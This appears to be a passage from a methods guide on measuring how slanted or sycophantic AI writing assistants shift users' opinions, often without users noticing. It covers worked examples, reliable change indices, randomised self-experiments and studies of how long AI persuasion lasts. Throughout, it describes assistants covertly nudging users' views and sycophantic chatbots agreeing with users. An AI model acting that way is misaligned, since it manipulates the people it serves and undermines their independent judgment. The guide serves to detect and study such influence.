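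If an assistant agrees with each user, the researcher adds another term to the equation, d × treatment × baseline, with the baseline measured from the middle of the scale. In the earlier example of a sycophantic chatbot, supporters moved from 4 to 4.3 and opponents from 2 to 1.7. If the control group doesn't move, b is zero but d is 0.3, because the assistant moved both groups 30% further from the middle. The researcher could not fit this term without a recorded baseline.

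### A worked example

Suppose 200 people write about standardised tests with a slanted assistant and 200 write alone. The answers have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the baselines correlate at 0.7 with the later answers. The groups average as follows:

| | Recorded baseline | After writing | Recalled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.40 |
| Control | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.04 |

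The assisted group rose by 0.50 and the control group by 0.05, so the shift is 0.45. The equation gives the same value for b because the recorded baselines are equal. If the assisted group had happened to start at 3.10 and still finished at 3.50, the equation would have corrected for the higher baseline. With c at 0.7, the correction would have been 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07, reducing the shift to 0.38.

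A researcher who had only the recalled baselines would calculate a rise of 0.10 in the assisted group and 0.01 in the control group. The estimated shift would be 0.09, a fifth of the real one. Comparing only the final answers would give a better estimate, 3.50 − 3.05 = 0.45.

The assisted writers also estimate what they would have answered without the tool. These estimates average 3.46, so the writers attribute 3.50 − 3.46 = 0.04 points to the tool on average. The researcher can now report three results side by side. The intervals show the range of values that are plausible given the data, assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 for remembered changes and 0.4 for attributed changes.

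| Result | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | (3.50 − 3.00) − (3.05 − 3.00) | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| Remembered change | (3.50 − 3.40) − (3.05 − 3.04) | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.19 |
| Attributed change | 3.50 − 3.46 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

Only the shift is clearly different from zero. The shift and the remembered change differ by 0.36 points, which is the error the assistant caused in people's recollections. The baselines give the same figure, because the assisted group misremembered its earlier opinion by 0.40 points and the control group by 0.04.

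It would be accurate to report that the assistant shifted opinions by 0.45 points on average, and that its users remembered a much smaller shift and attributed much less to the assistant. An average doesn't show how many people remembered a change, so these results don't mean that a fifth of the users noticed.

The researcher can count how many people in each group said their view had changed and check whether their recorded answers agree. Jordan and colleagues did this for 26,333 pairs of answers. The answer changed in about 30% of the pairs. In 39% of those cases the person reported the change correctly, in 50% they reported no change, and in 11% they reported a change in the opposite direction. By the same counts, only about 40% of all reported changes matched the recorded answers.

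Not all of these mismatches are failures of self-knowledge, because some changes in answers were probably random, and a person may notice a real change too small to move her to the next point on the scale. The control group shows how common mismatches are without the treatment. Jordan and colleagues counted 29% of control answers and 34% of treated answers as inaccurate. Without a control group, they would have attributed mismatches to the treatment that would mostly have occurred anyway.

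### Measures that do not ask about opinions

The procedure uses people's stated opinions to estimate the shift and doesn't require them to judge the assistant's influence. Some people may hide an opinion or give the one they think the researcher wants, so researchers can also measure what people write, choose or do.

Raters who don't know which group a writer was in can judge which side each sentence of the writer's text supports. In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, different raters gave the same label 84% of the time. But a writer may accept an assistant's words without believing them. The assisted posts in that experiment leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence on, before most writers had seen many arguments, so some of the difference in the writing was probably not due to persuasion. Having people write about the issue again a week later, without the assistant,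 would be more informative. If a language model does the rating, people should check a sample of its ratings, because the model may share the assistant's slant.

A keystroke log records which suggestions appeared, how long they stayed on screen and which ones the writer accepted. It is the best evidence that the assistant delivered the slant the researcher intended. It can also reveal control participants who pasted in text from their own chatbot. If a fifth of the control group did this and their opinions moved as far as those of the assisted group, the estimated shift would fall from 0.45 to 0.36. The researcher should report these cases but keep them in the analysis, because dropping people from only one group can make the groups differ. Logs don't record opinions, and they can't show how accepting a suggestion affects them, because people choose which suggestions to accept.

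**Later choices.** In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked participants to decide whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. Participants first made 150 judgments alone, as a baseline. In 300 further rounds, they gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change theirs. They followed the AI's advice by changing their answer in 33% of the rounds where it disagreed with them, and changed it in 0.3% of those where it agreed. Their initial answers, given before they saw the AI's, also became more biased, a sign that the AI had altered their own judgment. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* uses a stricter test, in which people classify tissue samples with a biased AI and then classify more without it, to see whether they repeat its errors.

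A comparable test for opinions would record whether people sign a petition, or which of two articles they choose to read, some days after using the assistant. A yes-or-no choice contains less information than a scale, so this test would need more people. Suppose a person signs whenever her opinion is above some threshold, and half the control group signs. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would raise the share from 50% to 58%, and detecting this would take about 620 people per group, rather than the 393 needed with a scale. If only 10% of the control group signs, it would take about 1,050. Real choices also depend on much besides opinion, such as whether people ever sign petitions, so the true numbers would be higher.

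**Donations.** The researcher can give each participant a small bonus to keep or divide between a group that campaigns for standardised tests and one that campaigns against them. Because giving costs money, participants have less reason to answer insincerely. But the amount they give also depends on how generous they are, how much they need the money and what they think of the two organisations. Someone persuaded by the assistant may still keep the whole bonus. If most people do, the researcher can hardly detect a shift this way.

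**Implicit tests** infer an attitude from how quickly a person responds. In the best known, the Implicit Association Test, people sort words using two keys. Words about standardised testing share a key with pleasant words in one round and with unpleasant words in another. If Ruth is faster when testing shares a key with pleasant words, this counts as a favourable association. She can't easily fake the result, though she could slow down on purpose.

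The evidence that implicit tests track attitude change is poor. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, that had tried to change people's scores on implicit measures. The scores usually changed by less than 0.3 standard deviations, and these changes did not account for changes in what people said or did. In a 2016 publication, Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine ways of reducing implicit racial preferences, with 6,321 participants. All nine worked immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. Most of this research concerns prejudice and similar associations rather than opinions on policy, so an implicit test might do better or worse in a study of writing assistants.

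Implicit tests are also less stable than self-reports. In Gawronski and colleagues' data, scores from one occasion to the next had an average correlation of 0.54 for implicit tests and 0.75 for self-reports. At these correlations between baseline and later scores, detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would take 278 people per group with an implicit test and 172 with self-reports.

An ordinary survey question can help measure an unnoticed shift, because people who miss the change or its cause still know their current opinion. Ruth, for example, can report that she now favours the tests. Comparison with the control group provides the evidence of change and cause that she can't report. A study therefore doesn't need an implicit test just because the shift went unnoticed. For most studies, the survey should remain the main measure, with one later choice or unaided text to check whether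 people's answers carry over to what they do.

If the measures disagree, the researcher should look for the reason rather than side with the majority. If survey answers shift but donations do not, people may have only claimed to change their views, or donations may be too crude a measure to detect the change. The researcher should state in advance, in the published plan, how large a change in donations the study could detect.

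### Signs of a bad measurement

A reader can spot several serious faults from a study's description of its methods.

| What the study did | Why the result is unreliable |
|---|---|
| Asked people afterwards what they used to think, and subtracted | In the worked example, this gives 0.09 instead of 0.45 |
| Compared opinions before and after, with no control group | It credits the assistant with everything else that happened, including the effects of writing |
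| Asked about slant or influence before measuring attitudes | People may adjust their opinions once they suspect a slant |
| Measured only the slant of the text | People can publish a sentence without believing it |
| Analysed only the people who accepted suggestions | They chose to accept them, so they no longer match the control group |
| Found that users were satisfied, and concluded that the assistant had not influenced them | Satisfaction and influence can occur together |

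Without a control group, the estimate in the worked example would be only slightly off, because the before-and-after change is 0.50 and the shift is 0.45. The error would be much larger if the district announced disappointing test results between the two surveys and the news lowered everyone's support by half a point. The assisted group would then finish where it started, and the assistant would seem to have had no effect.

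Satisfaction is the most likely of these to mislead a company evaluating its own assistant, because companies already collect user ratings. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of the users whose view the assistant supported called it knowledgeable, even though these assistants shifted opinions. Influence may raise the ratings, since suggestions seem more sensible to someone who has come to agree with them. A company can learn more by giving a random set of consenting users a version with a different slant, or none, and comparing the groups' attitudes a few weeks later.

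## Tracking one person's opinions over repeated use

A school district that compared groups of parents could find that an autocomplete tool shifts opinions by 0.45 points on average. Ruth, whose answers rose from 3.0 to 3.5, could not learn from that average whether the tool had shifted hers. It may have shifted them a lot or not at all, and random variation in one person's answers can easily hide or imitate a shift of this size.

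### How far one person has to move

Psychotherapists have a similar problem, because a trial can show that clients improve on average without showing which ones improved. *Clinical Significance* (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) describes a reliable change index for judging individual clients, which compares a person's change with the changes that measurement error alone would produce.

The calculation starts from test-retest reliability, the correlation between two sets of answers that the same people give when nothing is thought to have changed them. At a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of the variation in people's scores is noise. The index then takes three steps:

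standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

standard error of the difference = √2 × standard error of measurement

reliable change index = (later score − earlier score) / standard error of the difference

The √2 accounts for error in both scores. Measurement error alone would put the index above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so Jacobson and Truax count anything beyond those values as reliable change. In their example, a client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a measure with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is 4.74 and the index is 3.16, which counts as reliable change.

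On Ruth's scale, the standard deviation is 1.0. If the reliability is 0.8, the standard error of measurement is 0.447 and the standard error of the difference is 0.632, so she would have to move 1.96 × 0.632 = 1.24 points for the change to count as reliable. Her half-point change gives an index of 0.79, and noise alone would produce a change at least that large 43% of the time. Even with a reliability of 0.95, she would have to move 0.62 points. But if 200 users and 200 people in a control group differed by half a point on average, the difference would be five times its standard error.

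Ruth's opinion may have changed even if the measured change falls short of the threshold. Suppose the tool raised the opinions of all 200 users by exactly half a point. At a reliability of 0.8, only about 25 would pass the threshold, and a researcher who counted them might report that the tool had influenced one user in eight. If it had influenced nobody, about ten would still pass, half in each direction.

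The threshold also depends on which reliability figure goes into the formula. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a questionnaire for stroke patients, mentions a debate over whether to use Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the questions agree with one another on a single occasion. For opinions, alpha can be misleading because it misses variation from day to day. If alpha is 0.95 but the test-retest reliability is 0.8, a researcher who uses alpha will set the threshold at 0.62, and noise alone will exceed it about a third of the time. But if the two surveys used to calculate test-retest reliability were months apart, some people really changed their minds in between, and the formula treats those changes as noise. A report should therefore give full details of the method, as *Reliable change and the reliable change index* recommends.

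Ruth can still use the group result to estimate her own shift. If she resembles the people in the experiment, her best estimate before looking at her own answers is the average shift of 0.45. If individual shifts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3, her own measured change should count for only about 18% of the estimate, because it is so noisy. A neighbour whose answers fell by half a point should still guess that the tool had raised her opinion by about 0.3. That guess is reasonable for someone like her, but it depends very little on her own answers.

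### More questions, more days and written reasons

Asking more questions, or asking on more days, reduces the noise. The table assumes that a single question has a reliability of 0.5, as in the earlier example, and that the noise is separate for each question and each day.

| Questions in each survey | Surveys before, and again after | Change needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.48 points |
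| 4 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.34 |

Nineteen questions would raise the reliability to 0.95. The threshold would then be 0.57 rather than 0.62, because averaging more answers also makes the scores less spread out. But it's hard to write 19 different questions about standardised tests, and Ruth's answers to them wouldn't vary independently. If her son came home in tears over a practice paper, all 19 answers might drop together.

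Surveys on different days deal with this better. They also show how much Ruth's own answers vary, whereas the index uses a noise figure from a group, which may be wrong for someone with unusually firm or unsettled views. But seven weekly surveys before she starts using the tool and seven afterwards would take more than three months. Even then, a real half-point shift would pass the threshold only 55% of the time, compared with 81% with 13 surveys before and 13 after. Ruth may also start repeating her last answers from memory, which would make her opinion look steadier than it is.

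She could also write a dated statement every month, without the assistant, saying what the district should do and why. Comparing the statements can show what changed as well as how much. If the point that teachers overlook some able pupils first appears in November, and the log shows it in the tool's output in October, the tool is a plausible source, though she could also have heard it at a council meeting. To judge whether a later statement is more favourable to the tests than an earlier one, she should give both to someone who doesn't know which came first. The main drawback, apart from the effort, is that writing out reasons may itself strengthen or change her opinion.

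### Keeping the record

Because people often accept altered answers as their own, Ruth should store her answers where neither she nor the assistant can edit them. If she later thinks she marked the wrong number, she can add a dated note and leave the original unchanged. She could also give a friend a copy of the file, or only its hash, a short code calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character.

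The record needs the exact wording of the questions, the log of suggestions and, because assistants change too, the version of the assistant. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked chatbots for the same political judgments over several weeks. Between the first day and the 25th, the drift in their ratings of presidential actions grew by 0.06 to 0.14 points, but Mistral's drift reached 1.0 point because its system changed during the study. If something similar happened to Ruth's tool in January, her answers from before and after the change would reflect two different assistants.

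She should answer each new survey before looking at any old one. It's safest to leave the old ones closed until the series is over, because seeing last month's answers even after finishing this month's survey could affect her answers next month.

A dated file of someone's political opinions is also sensitive, particularly if an employer or the assistant's maker holds it. Ruth should decide who can read it and be able to delete it. Deleting the whole file only ends the measurement, but deleting selected answers would distort the result as much as changing them.

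### A real change may have another cause

Suppose Ruth averages 3.0 in September and 4.4 the following June. Her index is 2.2, so noise is unlikely to explain the change, but the index does not identify the cause. In those nine months the district published its results, her son sat his first test, and two friends on the council argued at every meeting for testing. Any of these could have changed her answers. Over several years, so could growing older or her children leaving the school.

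Comparing months of heavy and light use doesn't solve the problem, because Ruth chooses when to use the tool. She might write more pages about the tests because her opinion of them is already improving. She could check whether her opinions have also changed on issues she never wrote about with the tool, but that wouldn't rule out the influence of news about testing, which would affect only her opinion of testing.

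Studies that follow existing users also have this problem, and they lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, about their well-being. Only 439 answered the second survey, on average about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers applied a statistical correction for selective dropout, but they had not assigned participants to continue or stop using chatbots. A similar study of opinions would probably lose the users whom the assistant annoyed.

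### Switching the assistant on and off at random

Ruth can separate the assistant's influence from other causes by choosing at random when to use it, as doctors sometimes do when testing a treatment on a single patient. She divides 16 weeks into eight fortnights and draws lots to choose the four in which she will use the assistant to write about testing. In the other four she writes about testing without it. At the end of each fortnight she answers the four questions. News and friends still influence her, but because of the random draw, they are unlikely to do so mainly in the assisted fortnights.

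There are 70 ways to choose four fortnights out of eight. If the assistant has no effect, the chance that the four assisted fortnights have either the four highest scores or the four lowest is 2 in 70, or about 3%. With six fortnights, three of them assisted, the chance would be 2 in 20, or 10%, so even a perfect separation would not be convincing.

She could instead alternate between two assistants with opposite slants. This should double the difference if both shift her opinions equally, and someone else can set them up without telling her which one she is using. Either way, she would need to write regularly on one subject for four months.

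The more serious difficulty is carry-over, an after-effect that also distorts experiments in which people write once with the assistant and once without. If the first assisted fortnight permanently raises Ruth's opinion, her record will show a single rise, which a news story that week could also have caused. If she uses two assistants with opposite slants, the second would have to undo the first one's effect before it could show any of its own.

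In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X to a chronological feed or one ordered by the platform's algorithm. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Switching to the algorithm moved the views of people who had previously used the chronological feed 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had previously used it. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they continued to follow them after it was off. A researcher who had tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off might have concluded that it had no influence. The two results come from different people, who had chosen or accepted different feeds beforehand, so the experiment did not directly test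 what happens when one person switches back and forth.

Long breaks between periods would reduce carry-over, but a month may not be enough. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If Ruth's half-point faded at that rate, about 0.2 points would be left when the next period began. Adding a month's break between the eight fortnights would also lengthen the trial to nearly a year.

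Randomising issues instead of periods avoids most of the problem. Ruth could list 20 local questions, such as a new car park or longer library hours, and record her opinion on each. A friend would then toss a coin for each proposal to decide whether the assistant favoured or opposed it while she wrote about it. Arguments about parking are unlikely to change her mind about the library. If the assistant moved her half a point towards its side on each issue, the two sets of issues would end up a point apart. With ten issues in each set and the same measurement noise as before, the standard error would be 0.632 × √(2/10) = 0.28, or somewhat more if she is easier to sway on some issues.

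This takes 20 pieces of writing and 80 survey questions each time. It could show that such an assistant influences Ruth, but it would not show what had happened to her opinion of standardised tests.

### How long shifts last

Earlier studies of AI persuasion followed participants for only one or two months. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed up after five to ten months. In the original experiments, models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had argued for a policy in a text conversation, while a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Of the 4,055 participants, 2,782 (69%) rated the policies again.

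Among the people who returned, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the AI initially raised donations, but about four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. They had not planned the follow-up in advance, but they used the analysis they had specified for the original experiments.

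Together with the one-month result, this suggests that such effects fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but about 14% remained. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models. Hackenburg also led the earlier study, so the results don't come from independent teams.

In a smaller experiment, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*) reported that the effect grew over time. Fifty-three people rated how immoral various acts were. A chatbot then tried to make them more lenient about acts they had rated above the middle of the scale and stricter about those they had rated below it. Other acts served as a control, with a neutral conversation. Forty-seven of them rated the acts again about two weeks later. For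 the acts where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 just after it and 6.81 at the follow-up.

The last drop was not statistically significant, and the control ratings fell over the same two weeks. After subtracting the change in the control ratings, the effect was 0.47 points both times. The results therefore suggest that the shift lasted two weeks, but not that it grew. Some of the shift could be the usual drift of extreme ratings toward the middle, since the chatbot always argued in that direction, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out.

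In all these studies, researchers had told the chatbot to change people's minds. No available study seems to have checked people's opinions weeks or months after they used a slanted writing assistant. A shift from co-writing might fade faster than one from a debate, because the suggestions are shorter and less forceful. But it might last longer if people come to regard the arguments as their own.

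### Whether repeated use adds up

Suppose each session with an assistant shifts Ruth's opinion by 0.2 standard deviations, and 40% of any shift remains a month later. If she uses the assistant once a month and the effects add, her total shift just after a session will level off at 0.2 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.33. If she uses it every week, about 81% of the shift will survive from one session to the next, and the total will level off at about 1.0, five times the effect of one session. These totals are probably too high, because the assistant would start repeating arguments she had already heard.

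Existing studies of repeated use provide little evidence on whether opinion shifts build up from session to session. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to use none. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to seek advice from AI relative to friends and family (d = 0.19), a difference that appeared early and persisted. Their sense that the chatbot understood them kept growing, but their certainty in their own perspective did not. Most of the effect on advice-seeking and certainty therefore did not build up over sessions, though neither is the same as an opinion on an issue.

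*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) had Italian adults discuss the same issue with one of four models once a week for four weeks. The issue was climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion. The researchers measured personality and trust in AI before each conversation but not opinions on the topic, so the data can show only whether people felt their opinions had changed. The study had no group without AI, and the final dataset contains only the 770 of 2,644 registered participants who completed everything and passed the quality checks.

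Trust could also make an assistant more influential over time. In the interviews for *Reactive Writers*, people whose views and style matched the assistant's came to trust it and rely on it more as they wrote, while those it kept contradicting became more frustrated. Each interview covered only one session, but if the same thing happens over months, the assistant's critics will stop using it, and most of the people it can influence will be those who already lean its way.

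Longer randomised experiments are feasible. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers working with OpenAI assigned people to different kinds of daily AI conversation for a month to study whether they would come to prefer sharing their feelings with AI rather than with people. A study of opinions could give each person 12 writing sessions and randomly assign whether none, one, four or all 12 used a slanted assistant on the issue being studied. The last slanted session would fall on the same day for everyone who had one, and a survey a month later would show whether 12 slanted sessions had left a larger shift than one.
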